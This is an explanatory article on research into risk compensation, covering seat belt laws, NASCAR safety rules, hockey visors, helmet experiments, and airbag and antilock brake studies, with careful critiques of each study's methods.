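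With data from 51 places over 15 years, a regression can make all these comparisons at once. It includes a "state effect" for each state, which accounts for anything that stays the same there, such as mountain roads or a harsh climate. A "year effect" accounts for anything that changes everywhere at the same time, such as the spread of airbags. Staggered adoption, in which places get the measure at different times, makes the comparison more convincing, because a recession or a new kind of car might coincide with one state's law but is unlikely to coincide with forty states' laws.

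### How belts and deaths can rise together

Cohen and Einav wanted to know the effect of wearing belts as well as the effect of the laws because, in theory, drivers take more risks when they feel the belt's protection. They used surveys in which observers at intersections counted the people wearing belts. But people choose whether to wear a belt, which seriously confounds the estimate of its effect.

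Drivers in a mountainous, icy state may wear belts more often than drivers in a flat, dry one because they know their roads are dangerous. More people may also die there, pedestrians included, because of the ice. A researcher who compares the two states will then find that higher belt use goes with more pedestrian deaths, even if nobody has ever driven faster because of a belt. The same thing can happen within one state over time if a bad year on the roads leads officials to run a seat belt campaign. Cohen and Einav think this probably explains why some earlier studies, including Garbacz's later ones, found more deaths where belt use was higher.

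They showed the problem by estimating the relationship in three ways. The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 10 percent (not 10 percentage points). All three methods adjust for factors such as income, traffic density and speed limits.

| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Year effects only | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Year and state effects | −0.5% | −1.2% |
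| Year and state effects, with laws as instruments | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

The figure for occupants in the first row implies that seat belts kill more of their wearers than they save. That is hard to believe, because laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. Since the method is so wrong about occupants, its pedestrian figure deserves little trust as evidence of compensation. Adding state effects reverses both signs because it removes the lasting differences between icy states and dry ones. It does not remove changes within a state, such as the campaign after a bad year.

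### Laws as instruments

To deal with those changes, Cohen and Einav used the laws as instrumental variables. An instrument is something that shifts belt use but has no other connection with deaths. They first predicted belt use in each state and year from the law in force and the other variables. Laws with secondary enforcement, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offense, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Laws with primary enforcement, which let police stop a car for the missing belt alone, raised it by about 22 points. Cohen and Einav then related deaths to predicted rather than observed belt use. The predicted figures exclude, for example, a rise in belt use caused by a snowy winter in one state, as well as random errors in the roadside surveys.

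This correction more than doubled the estimated benefit to occupants, and the effect on people outside cars was no longer statistically significant. The effect was also insignificant when Cohen and Einav looked only at pedestrians.

The method fails if states passed laws because deaths were already rising. Cohen and Einav argue that politics mattered more. Opponents of the laws talked about individual rights and the risk of discriminatory policing, and a government history of the legislation attributes the timing largely to crowded legislative agendas. A statistical test also found no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state would pass a law. The method also assumes that the laws affect deaths only through belt use, which is harder to check. If a state launched a general road safety campaign along with its law, the campaign could make drivers more careful and hide some compensation.

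A result that is not significant also doesn't rule out an effect. When the analysis measures belt use in percentage points, the central estimate implies that the 22-point rise from a primary law is associated with about 5 percent more deaths outside cars. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of nearly 15 percent. So the study gives no good evidence of compensation, but it cannot exclude the 5 percent deterioration in driving that cancelled half the benefit in the invented state above.

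One result did point toward compensation. When Cohen and Einav left out belt use and related the laws directly to the logarithm of the death rate, primary laws were associated with a statistically significant increase of about 9 percent in deaths outside cars. The effect disappeared when they used the death rate itself. They concluded that something other than belt use was responsible, but could not identify it. They acknowledged that this made primary laws an invalid instrument for deaths outside cars. Using only secondary laws as the instrument did not change their conclusion.

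An overestimated benefit can look like compensation. The federal road safety agency expected that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimate for occupants was about 1,500 to 3,000. Treating the agency's number as the expected reduction and theirs as the actual one would give an offset ratio between 0.46 and 0.73. But Cohen and Einav trace the gap to the agency's method, which inferred the benefit from belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of belt use on the road. The agency had probably expected too much, so the gap is not evidence that drivers took more risks.

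### Twenty-two more years of data

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis, got nearly the same results, and extended the data to 2019. In the added years, 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement.

They also addressed a flaw in staggered comparisons that economists had only recently understood. The usual regression sometimes compares a state that has just passed a law with states that passed theirs years before. Suppose State A's older law is still taking effect and lowers the state's death rate by 2 in the year that State B passes its law. State B's law immediately lowers the death rate there by 1, and nothing else changes in either state. Compared with State A, State B's death rate appears to have risen by 1, so a law that saved lives looks harmful. The regression averages bad comparisons like this with good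 ones.

Anderson and colleagues therefore used a newer estimator, by Sun and Abraham, which compares states that adopted a given type of law with states that never adopted that type. Every comparison state except New Hampshire had the other type of belt law. Another estimator, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, can also use states that have not yet adopted the law for comparison, and it gave similar results for occupants.

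Across the main estimates, primary laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. A year-by-year analysis supports a causal interpretation of the primary-law result. Before states adopted primary laws, their occupant deaths followed the same trend as elsewhere. This is consistent with parallel trends but cannot prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the laws. In the usual regression, occupant deaths were about 5 percent lower in the year the law took effect and nearly 9 percent lower four or more years later. With the newer estimator, the decline was more gradual and reached about 8 percent.

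Deaths outside cars showed no such break. In the main specifications, none of the laws had a statistically significant effect on these deaths, and in the year-by-year regression, the estimates after a primary law were all slightly negative.

The exceptions are in the notes and appendix. With the logarithm of deaths, primary laws were again associated with about 10 percent more deaths outside cars in the original period, but the estimate was only marginally significant, and not even that when the data were extended to 2019. The newer estimator, also applied to logarithms, showed a marginally significant rise of about 5 percent after secondary laws. The most serious exceptions come from weighting states by population, so that California counts for more than Wyoming. In three of four such specifications, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law was associated with significantly more deaths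 outside cars, which Anderson and colleagues describe as consistent with risk compensation. Two of those three are the same estimate with different margins of error, and the usual regression showed no significant rise over the full period to 2019. But the third comes from the newer estimator on the full data and is a rise of about 9 percent.

Some results like these will occur by chance when researchers try this many specifications. They are still consistent with modest compensation in some states. But compensation large enough to cancel the benefit of belts, as Peltzman's original result suggested, is very hard to reconcile with the fall in occupant deaths and the lack of any consistent rise in deaths among everyone else.

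### What the design needs

Seat belt laws were unusually convenient to study because dozens of states adopted much the same measure on known dates spread over more than a decade, and politics determined most of those dates. With only two or three states, any local event could have been mistaken for an effect of the law. If every state had acted in the same month, researchers would have had to predict the whole country's death rate, as Peltzman did. The comparison also works only if one state's law doesn't affect driving in the states it is compared with. If New York's law and the publicity around it had changed habits in New Jersey, New Jersey would have been a poor guide to what would have happened in New York without the law.

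Counting unprotected victims works only if the safety measure doesn't protect them, even indirectly, and careless conduct harms them often enough for a change to stand out from chance. Cohen and Einav's data included 35,000 occupant deaths a year but only about 5,000 deaths of people outside cars, which was barely enough for a precise answer. Researchers also need to know how many people were exposed to the danger. Cohen and Einav had no figures on how much people walked or cycled in each state, so a fall in walking could have hidden worse driving.

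Finally, every place has to count the harm in the same way before and after the measure. Deaths meet this condition fairly well, because a national database records every fatal crash under one definition. Crashes in general don't meet it, because the police never hear of many minor ones, and whether they attend one can depend on the region and even the time of day. Cohen and Einav counted crashes in 17 states over six years and found no significant effect of belt use, but they put little weight on the result for this reason.

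## Sport: repeated races, helmets and protective gear

Road data are messy because states differ in their weather, their roads and how much their drivers drink, and nobody records how each person drives. Professional sport avoids many of these problems. The same competitors meet repeatedly under similar conditions, officials record what happens, and a new equipment rule usually starts on a known date.

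Most of the racing research uses data from NASCAR, which runs America's main stock car series. O'Roark's *Safety at the racetrack* gives several reasons why these data are cleaner than highway data. NASCAR postpones races when it rains, and its drivers are sober professionals who know the dangers. Compliance is not a problem either, whereas a seat belt law changes the behavior of only some motorists.

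### More accidents, fewer injuries

In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied whether safer race cars made NASCAR drivers more reckless. They compared two decades of accident reports with the introduction of new safety requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). They measured recklessness by counting accidents and cautions (periods when officials slow the whole field after an incident), according to The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*

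A NASCAR study covering 1972 to 1993 had as its main estimate that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, according to the racing blog Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*. *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that total injuries still fell.

These figures imply an offset ratio of roughly 0.18, if a 10 percent safer car means 10 percent fewer injuries per accident and 2 percent more reckless driving means 2 percent more accidents. If there were 100 injuries before, the safer car alone would cut them to 90, but the extra accidents would raise the number to 91.8, cancelling 1.8 of the expected reduction of 10. A later study by Andrew Maness, which *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014) summarizes, covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. It found up to 3.8 percent more recklessness for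 the same safety improvement, which gives a ratio of at most 0.34. Both ratios count only harm to drivers.

A car's safety is hard to measure. Injuries per accident, the obvious measure, falls whenever minor accidents become more common. Suppose a season has 100 accidents and 10 injuries, and closer racing the next year adds 20 accidents without injuries. The injury rate drops from 10 percent to 8.3 percent. A researcher using this measure would conclude that the cars had become safer and the drivers more reckless, even though the cars had not changed.

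Accidents could also rise because a safer sport attracts bolder drivers, even if no individual drives differently. Sobel and Nesbit checked this by looking separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty and Bobby Allison, and found that these five also had more accidents as the cars got safer. Comparing drivers with their own earlier records removes lasting differences in talent or temperament, just as state effects remove lasting differences between states in the seat belt studies. It doesn't remove the effect of age, or of anything else that changed for the whole field over those years.

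### The head restraint rule of 2001

A sudden rule change is easier to study than two decades of gradual improvement. In October 2001, NASCAR required all drivers in three of its series to wear head-and-neck restraints, according to HowStuffWorks' *How NASCAR Safety Works*. In a crash, the seat belts hold a driver's body while the head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of the skull. The restraint makes the head and body move together, according to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*.

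Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used data on individual races to study a major safety regulation. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, identifies it as the neck restraint rule, which Sobel and Nesbit's data did not cover. Pope and Tollison found that accidents on the track increased, as did the risk to spectators and pit crews. According to a passage reproduced on Econlib, the rule also almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. An offset ratio based only on drivers' serious injuries would therefore be close to zero, and it would miss the added risk to bystanders, whom a neck restraint cannot protect.

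News reports from the time describe the same pattern. Five years after the star driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona in February 2001, ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents had become more frequent, but that injuries had fallen and nobody had died in competition in about 3,000 crashes.

### What else changed in racing

Tracks also began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002. Drivers may have responded to the softer walls as well as to the restraint rule, and a simple comparison of races before and after October 2001 can't separate the two effects. If Earnhardt's death frightened drivers into racing carefully for a few months, some of the later rise in accidents was only a return to normal.

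A new car can cause accidents simply because drivers and crews are not used to it. Nesbit expected accidents to rise at first for this reason when NASCAR introduced a safer model, the Car of Tomorrow, in March 2007. Jayski's *Study* (2007) reports his prediction that the accident rate would stay higher even after they had learned to handle it. Researchers can use this difference in timing to separate compensation from unfamiliarity, whose effect should fade with experience.

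A safety measure can also change how a race unfolds. In 1987, Bobby Allison's car went airborne at 210 miles per hour and nearly flew into the grandstand at Talladega. NASCAR responded by requiring restrictor plates, which limit the air reaching the engine, at its two fastest tracks. Qualifying speeds dropped from more than 200 miles per hour to an average of just under 187 in 2000 and 2001. Many drivers complained that the plates caused pileups, and O'Roark describes one at Talladega in October 2001 that eliminated 16 of the 43 cars. Cars with the same limited power tend to run in a tight pack, so one driver's mistake can wreck many cars. A safety measure could therefore increase accidents even if every driver stayed as careful as before.

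Rivalry also affects how much risk drivers take. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR's top series from 1990 through 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the rankings threatened to overtake them, and this threat affected crashes more than the chance to move up did. If the standings became tighter while the cars became safer, a study that ignored the standings would wrongly attribute the extra crashes to the safety measures. The points system also changed in 2004, when NASCAR began deciding its championship through a format called the Chase, which in Building Speed's view encouraged riskier driving. This change came in the middle of the period that Maness studied.

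The organizers may have had their own reasons to tolerate rough driving. *The demand for aggressive behavior in American stock car racing* (2011) found that aggressive driving was very important in drawing television viewers. If officials became more lenient once drivers were less likely to get hurt, that leniency would cause part of the rise in accidents.

The findings of Sobel and Nesbit and of Pope and Tollison could still be correct. The two studies cover different periods and found changes in the same direction, so a single coinciding event is less likely to explain both results. But NASCAR's rules, like the federal ones that Peltzman studied, apply to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. Chong and Restrepo (2017), who studied ice hockey, criticize both studies for relying on imperfect measures of risk-taking and for being unable to account for trends in accidents.

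### Hockey players with and without visors

Ice hockey has a comparison group, which NASCAR lacks. Chong and Restrepo (2017), in *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, studied visors, the transparent shields that protect a player's eyes and face. Between 2001 and 2006, visors were optional in the National Hockey League (NHL) but compulsory in the other leagues whose records they used. Of the 833 players in the study, 268 chose to wear one in the NHL and 565 did not. Many things change for every player who moves between leagues, but only the 565 wore a visor in one league and not the other, so the 268 serve as the comparison group.

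Chong and Restrepo measured risk-taking by penalty minutes, the time a player spends off the ice for offenses such as tripping or elbowing an opponent. The table shows the averages per game.

| Players | NHL | Leagues requiring visors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wore a visor by choice | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Wore one only when required | 0.93 | 1.60 | 0.67 |

Penalty time rose for both groups, but by 0.15 minutes more for the players who had to start wearing a visor (a difference-in-differences estimate). After adjusting for player, league and season, Chong and Restrepo estimate the effect at 0.19 minutes a game, about a sixth of the average.

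The NHL canceled its 2004 season because of a lockout, and many players temporarily joined leagues that required visors. That season, players who normally went without a visor received 0.4 more penalty minutes a game than those who normally wore one. Chong and Restrepo report that the two groups had behaved similarly in the preceding NHL seasons, and that the difference vanished when the players returned to the NHL.

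This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the result depends on whether the increase is measured in minutes or percentages. In percentage terms, the averages in the table rose by 81 percent for the players who always wore visors and by 72 percent for the others. Minutes are the right measure if a stricter league adds about the same penalty time to everyone's record. If the league instead punishes every foul more heavily, percentages are a better guide, because rougher players commit more fouls. Further checks by Chong and Restrepo suggest that other differences between the leagues do not explain their result. However, the study can't provide an offset ratio, because it measures penalty minutes rather than injuries.

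### A helmet that could not protect anyone

Racing drivers and hockey players know they are wearing protective gear, but Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether such gear affects people who aren't thinking about protection. They told 80 volunteers that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, then randomly assigned 39 to wear the eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The eye tracker was a pretext and recorded nothing.

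The volunteers then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and added to their imaginary winnings. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and anyone who hadn't stopped by then lost the money from that balloon. Each volunteer played 30 rounds, and their risk-taking score was their average number of presses on balloons that did not burst. The helmet group averaged 40.4 and the cap group 31.1. The helmet group also scored higher on a 40-item questionnaire about sensation seeking (23.2 against 18.8). Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, so the helmet doesn't seem to have increased risk-taking by making people calmer.

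Gamble and Walker assigned the headgear at random, so any initial differences between the two groups should have been due to chance. But their experiment shows a change in risk-taking in a game, which is different from recklessness. A player who plans to stop after n presses wins n units with a probability of about (128 − n)/128, so average winnings are highest at around 64 presses. The helmet group was closer to that number than the cap group.

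The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Gamble and Walker chose a sample size suited to detecting fairly large effects, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. They suggest that the helmet brought protection to mind without the wearers noticing. This would be related to social priming, a field in which other laboratories have often failed to reproduce well-known results. Gamble and Walker say their finding would need to be replicated in real settings before anyone could draw practical conclusions from it.

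In an earlier experiment, Fyhri and Phillips had people ride real bicycles downhill with and without a helmet. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more cautiously without it, but those who normally rode without one went no faster when they wore one. Gamble and Walker point out that the riders knew they were being tested both with and without a helmet, which may have affected how they rode.

### Who chooses to wear a helmet

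Outside the laboratory, people usually decide for themselves whether to wear a helmet, which confounds comparisons just as it did with seat belts. If mostly cautious skiers buy helmets, helmets will appear to make people careful, and the bias reverses if the buyers are mostly fast skiers.

Studies of skiing have linked helmet use to both more and less risk-taking. *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* (Ruedl, Posch and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of 700 uninjured skiers in which self-declared risk-takers were more likely to wear helmets. In another survey, of about 1,800 skiers and snowboarders, helmet users said they went more slowly than non-users. A third study found that people who wore a helmet only sometimes scored higher on sensation seeking than those who always or never did. Perhaps they wear it on days when they plan to ski hard, in which case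 even comparing the same person's days with and without a helmet would be misleading.

Ruedl and colleagues studied knee injuries, which a helmet can't prevent but faster skiing might cause. They questioned 82 skiers with a torn knee ligament and 446 uninjured skiers at an Austrian resort. Skiers who described themselves as risky had about five times the odds of a knee injury, after adjusting for age and skill. Helmet use had no significant link with knee injuries or with risk-taking. Among the risky skiers, 96 percent wore a helmet, compared with 95 percent of the cautious ones. However, only 24 people in the sample did not wear one, too few to rule out a sizable effect.

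Long-term figures are more reassuring. In a study that Ruedl and colleagues cite, helmet use rose from 8 to 84 percent between the winters of 1995/96 and 2011/12, while head injuries fell by 62 percent. Other studies they cite found that the overall injury rate on the slopes stayed constant or fell. These findings make a large offset unlikely, although changes in skis, slopes or the people skiing could hide a small one.

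In contact sports, it is often unclear whether protective gear prevents the injuries it is meant to prevent. Trabelsi, Boukhris and colleagues (2026) examined 25 systematic reviews in *What evidence supports primary prevention strategies for sport-related concussion?* and rated all of them critically low in quality. One review linked headgear to 36 percent fewer concussions in soccer but found no significant effect across several sports combined. Another, limited to randomized trials, found no significant effect in soccer or rugby. For mouthguards, one analysis found 26 percent fewer concussions and two found no significant change.

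Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that headgear may lead young rugby players to tackle more aggressively because they overestimate its protection. That is possible, but soft headgear is mainly designed to prevent cuts and grazes, so it may do little against concussion however carefully people play. One review found more concussions among players with custom-made mouthguards than among those with ordinary ones, and its authors speculated that overconfidence might explain the difference. But players who order custom mouthguards may be the ones who already play hardest.

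The most consistent evidence was for rules that restrict dangerous play. In one analysis, limits on body checking (deliberately slamming into an opponent) were associated with 58 percent fewer concussions in youth ice hockey. An earlier analysis of fewer studies found no significant effect. These rules leave players less room to compensate than helmets do, because they limit the risky conduct itself.

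### When a little more risk wins the race

The clearest signs of risk compensation in sport come from professionals. The evidence is much weaker for recreational skiers, as it was for ordinary motorists under seat belt laws. This may be because professionals gain more from taking risks. A motorist who drives slightly faster gets home a minute earlier, while a racing driver who squeezes through a narrow gap may win the race. Compensation may therefore be larger where a little more risk can bring a large competitive gain.

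This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bothner and colleagues show that rivalry affects how often drivers crash, but not that it makes them respond more strongly to safer equipment. Racing and hockey also have unusually detailed records, so researchers may find small changes there that they would miss on a ski slope. The rough ratios of 0.18 and 0.34 for NASCAR are well below the three quarters that Evans reported for drivers in a stationary car, who were not competing. Hockey players who had to wear visors took more penalties but scored slightly fewer goals, perhaps because the visors impaired their vision, so it is not clear that the extra aggression helped them.

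A racing driver who misjudges a gap is among the first to get hurt, which limits how much risk is worth taking. Frontier developers also have close rivals, but the danger to themselves restrains them less, so their risk-taking could offset more of a safety measure's benefit than a driver's would, even if the competitive gain were the same.

A more direct test would compare drivers who had a close rival behind them in the standings with drivers who did not, before and after the restraint rule of October 2001. If competition increases compensation, accidents should have risen more among the drivers with a close rival. Both groups got the restraint and the softer walls at the same time, so those changes alone would create a difference between the groups only if drivers with a close rival responded more strongly.

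## Airbags and antilock brakes: self-selection, random assignment and observed speed

NASCAR drivers all got head restraints at once, but airbags and antilock brakes spread through ordinary traffic over many years, so cars with and without them shared the roads. Most drivers chose their own cars, though, and people who pay for a safer car may drive differently from people who don't. Researchers have tried to get around this self-selection by modeling the decision to buy, assigning cars at random, and measuring how people drive instead of how often they crash.

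Risk compensation should look different for the two devices. An airbag cushions people in a crash but cannot prevent one, so if airbags make their owners collide more often, it must be because those owners drive differently. Antilock brakes, or ABS, keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and, on most surfaces, the car stops in a shorter distance. Counting pedestrian victims helped to detect changes in driving under seat belt laws, but it would not work for ABS, because ABS protects pedestrians too.

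### Careful drivers bought first

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, before airbags became compulsory in new cars. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes. Accidents are rare, so the researchers chose about half the sample from drivers who had been in at least one. They used a survey for data on the drivers and their cars, and state records for data on accidents.

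Statewide figures cannot show whether careful or reckless drivers bought the safer cars first. As with ski helmets, this self-selection could bias the result in either direction.

To deal with this, Winston and colleagues estimated several equations together. Two predict whether a driver's car has an airbag and whether it has ABS, and the others predict whether the driver has a collision or an injury accident that year. Each equation has an error term for everything the data leave out, such as the driver's temperament, and the model allows these terms to be correlated. If unrecorded caution makes someone both more likely to buy an airbag and less likely to crash, the correlation can account for that link, so it isn't counted as an effect of the airbag.

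The method also needs instruments, as the belt laws were for belt use. Winston and colleagues used insurance discounts for the devices and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device.

They concluded that safety-conscious drivers were the first to buy. Married drivers were more likely to have both devices, and drivers with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Drivers whom insurers consider risky, such as young men and people with a poor driving record, showed no special interest in either. However, parents of young children were less likely to have airbags, probably because early airbags could injure small passengers.

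Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers had offset the added safety by driving more aggressively to shorten their trips.

### Why the null result is indirect evidence

Nobody in this study measured how fast the drivers went. Their model starts with speed in it, and a simplified version shows what happens when speed drops out:

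accident risk = a × airbag + b × speed

speed = c × airbag

Here a is the airbag's effect at a given speed (negative if it protects), b is the effect of speed on risk, and c is how much faster people drive because they have an airbag. Substituting the second line into the first gives

accident risk = (a + bc) × airbag

A researcher can estimate only the sum a + bc from the data. A sum near zero could mean that the airbag is effective and drivers speed up, or that the airbag is poor and drivers drive as before. To tell these apart, the researcher needs an estimate of a from another source.

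Winston and colleagues took the forecast from engineers, who had predicted that early airbags would reduce the probability of an injury by 20 percent. They estimated a fall of about 20 percent for accidents with at least an evident injury, which implies an offset ratio of 0. In a footnote, they give the forecast for such injuries as up to 40 percent, which would make the ratio as high as 0.5. Neither ratio means much, because the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse and the standard error was 25 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 69 percent to a rise of 29 percent. Winston and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with a partial or complete offset, but it is also consistent with no offset.

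Collisions are a better test of whether airbags changed how people drove, because there were more than 600 of them and airbags cannot prevent them. If airbags had made drivers more aggressive, collisions should have increased. The estimated effect was a slight decrease, but it was not statistically significant. The study's closest measure of driver behavior therefore shows no sign of compensation.

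Peterson, Hoffer and Millner used insurance records to compare injury claims for car models before and after they got airbags. According to a review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research center, claims rose relative to other models in two of the four periods studied and did not change in the other two. Harless and Hoffer later asked whether the rise came from including rental cars. If people drive rented cars less carefully than their own, and rental companies buy many of the newest models, claims will rise without any change in how individuals drive.

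### Speeding tickets in Israel

Researchers can avoid relying on accidents by looking at traffic offenses. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched every speeding ticket that the Israeli police issued in 2018 with national vehicle records. They studied three systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead, or approach a pedestrian or cyclist. They did not study airbags or ABS. The data covered 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models.

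Car models with one of these warning systems had roughly 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets, after adjusting for the number of cars, the distance people drove them and the type of car. Vertlib and colleagues then added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign of how willing drivers were to break rules, and found the link between warning systems and speeding only for models with many parking tickets. They interpreted this to mean that only people prone to breaking rules compensate.

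This is possible, but the data describe car models, and the people who got the parking tickets may not be the people who got the speeding tickets. Parking tickets were also a raw count, so a popular model gets more of them simply because there are more of those cars. The analysis didn't adjust for the cars' age or engine power either. Newer and faster cars are probably more likely to have warning systems, and their owners may have driven fast before they had the systems. The Israeli records are better than accident data because they measure conduct, but they don't correct for self-selection.

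### The Munich taxis

The most reliable way to remove self-selection is to assign drivers to cars at random. In Munich, researchers including Aschenbrenner and Biehl did this with taxi drivers, using cars that were identical except that some had ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

The drivers with ABS did not have fewer accidents overall, but the two groups had different types of accidents. Later descriptions disagree about whether the brakes helped. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, writes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, which suggests that it reduced total harm. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that the ABS taxis had slightly more accidents, though not significantly more. It adds that in a further year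 of records from the same company, accidents were equally severe in both groups and the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. The two accounts may partly describe different years, but they lead to different offset ratios. If the outcome is the number of accidents, the whole expected benefit disappeared and the ratio is about 1. If the outcome is harm and Evans is right, the ratio is lower.

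A small benefit would also have been easy to miss. Evans mentions a forecast that fitting ABS to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. An experiment would need close to 500 severe crashes in each group to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

The behavioral data strengthen the case for compensation. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that drivers with ABS drove faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also braked extremely hard more often, though they may just have been using the brakes as intended. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

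This is the only study of these two devices that combines random assignment with measurements of driving in real traffic. Its main weakness is that the behavioral data came at least a year after the accident data, so they can't show that the observed habits caused the earlier accidents. Taxi drivers may also gain more than most motorists from finishing a trip quickly, which could make them more inclined to compensate.

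### Speeds from an Ohio overpass

In the 1990s, an analysis by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that cars with antilock brakes (ABS) had 24 percent fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28 percent more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Perhaps drivers trusted their new brakes and went too fast.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, tested this idea by measuring the speed of passing cars with a laser gun and filming their license plates from overpasses above four Ohio highways. They did both from behind, after the cars had gone under the bridge, so that drivers would not notice the equipment and slow down. They then used state records to match each plate to a vehicle identification number, which showed which brakes the car was built with.

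They obtained usable data on 7,464 vehicles. Those with ABS averaged 69.89 miles per hour and the others 69.50. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that also included the site, the road surface and the age of the car, but the cars with ABS were slightly faster at all four sites, by 0.2 to 0.6 miles per hour.

Taken by itself, this small, consistent gap is more than three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The age of the cars is a better explanation. Vehicles from model years 1995 to 2000 went about 1 mile per hour faster than older ones, and newer cars more often had ABS. If 78 percent of the cars with ABS and 37 percent of those without it came from the newest group, age alone would produce the whole gap. If drivers were compensating for ABS, the gap should have been larger on wet roads, where ABS is most useful, but it was about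 the same there (0.41 miles per hour) as on dry roads (0.35).

Some of the results Mazzae and colleagues report conflict with their null result. When they compared only drivers going at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 miles per hour, their table lists p-values for brake type between 0.001 and 0.011, which would normally count as significant. Their text nevertheless says that brake type made no significant difference above any of the speeds they tested. These tests seem to have adjusted only for road surface, so newer cars could again be the reason for the differences.

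Even if the whole speed gap were compensation, it would add only about 1 percent to the energy of a crash, which could hardly explain a 28 percent increase in fatal run-off-road crashes. The researchers used their laser gun in daylight, mostly on straight highways, and rarely in rain, so the added risk could have come from conditions they rarely or never observed. They also had no data on how closely drivers followed the car ahead.

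For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with ABS went no faster than those without, perhaps because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed. But they followed the vehicle ahead more closely, at an average of 2.2 seconds rather than 2.8. Nobody had assigned ABS to the taxis at random, so the difference may partly reflect who drove them. Even so, the result shows that measuring only speed can miss other forms of compensation.

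NHTSA's next study measured more kinds of driving behavior. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to 12 Ohio commuters for two months. Each drove for one month with ABS and one month without it, and half started with ABS. The researchers told the drivers that the study was testing recording equipment, and listed the brakes among the car's features. Brake type had no significant effect on speed, following distance, lane changes or any other measure.

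Each driver used both kinds of brakes, so self-selection could not explain a difference in driving between the two. The study found that younger and older drivers differed, so its measurements were sensitive enough to pick up some differences. But 12 drivers are too few to reveal a modest effect. The study also excluded anyone with a drunk-driving conviction or more than one crash in the previous five years, which kept out the most reckless drivers, who might have responded differently.

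### Did drivers misuse the brakes?

If drivers were not going faster, something else must explain why ABS had prevented fewer accidents than engineers expected. Drivers may not have known how to use it. In a national telephone survey by NHTSA, many drivers did not know what ABS did, and 18 percent did not know whether their own car had it. Many also misunderstood how the pedal feels when ABS is working, which could lead them to take their foot off the brake. In a test-track experiment, researchers suddenly moved a foam car into drivers' paths. On dry pavement, 69 percent of the drivers did not brake hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels.

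Misuse would reduce the benefit of ABS even if drivers didn't choose to take more risk. It would look the same as compensation in an accident study, because engineers had expected drivers to use the brakes properly.

People are also less likely to compensate for a safety device they don't know they have. In a closed-course experiment by Smiley and Rochford, drivers who had practiced hard braking with ABS, which most car buyers don't do, went faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. Drivers who had only heard an explanation of the benefits of ABS did not go significantly faster than those with ordinary brakes.

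Another theory was that drivers steered too sharply in an emergency. When ordinary brakes lock the front wheels, turning the steering wheel has little effect. With ABS the car still turns, so a panicked driver can swerve off the road. NHTSA's experiments confirmed that drivers sometimes steer too much, but few of them left the road because of it. By the end of 2002, Mazzae and colleagues reported that the agency had found no driver behavior or hardware fault that clearly explained the missing benefit.

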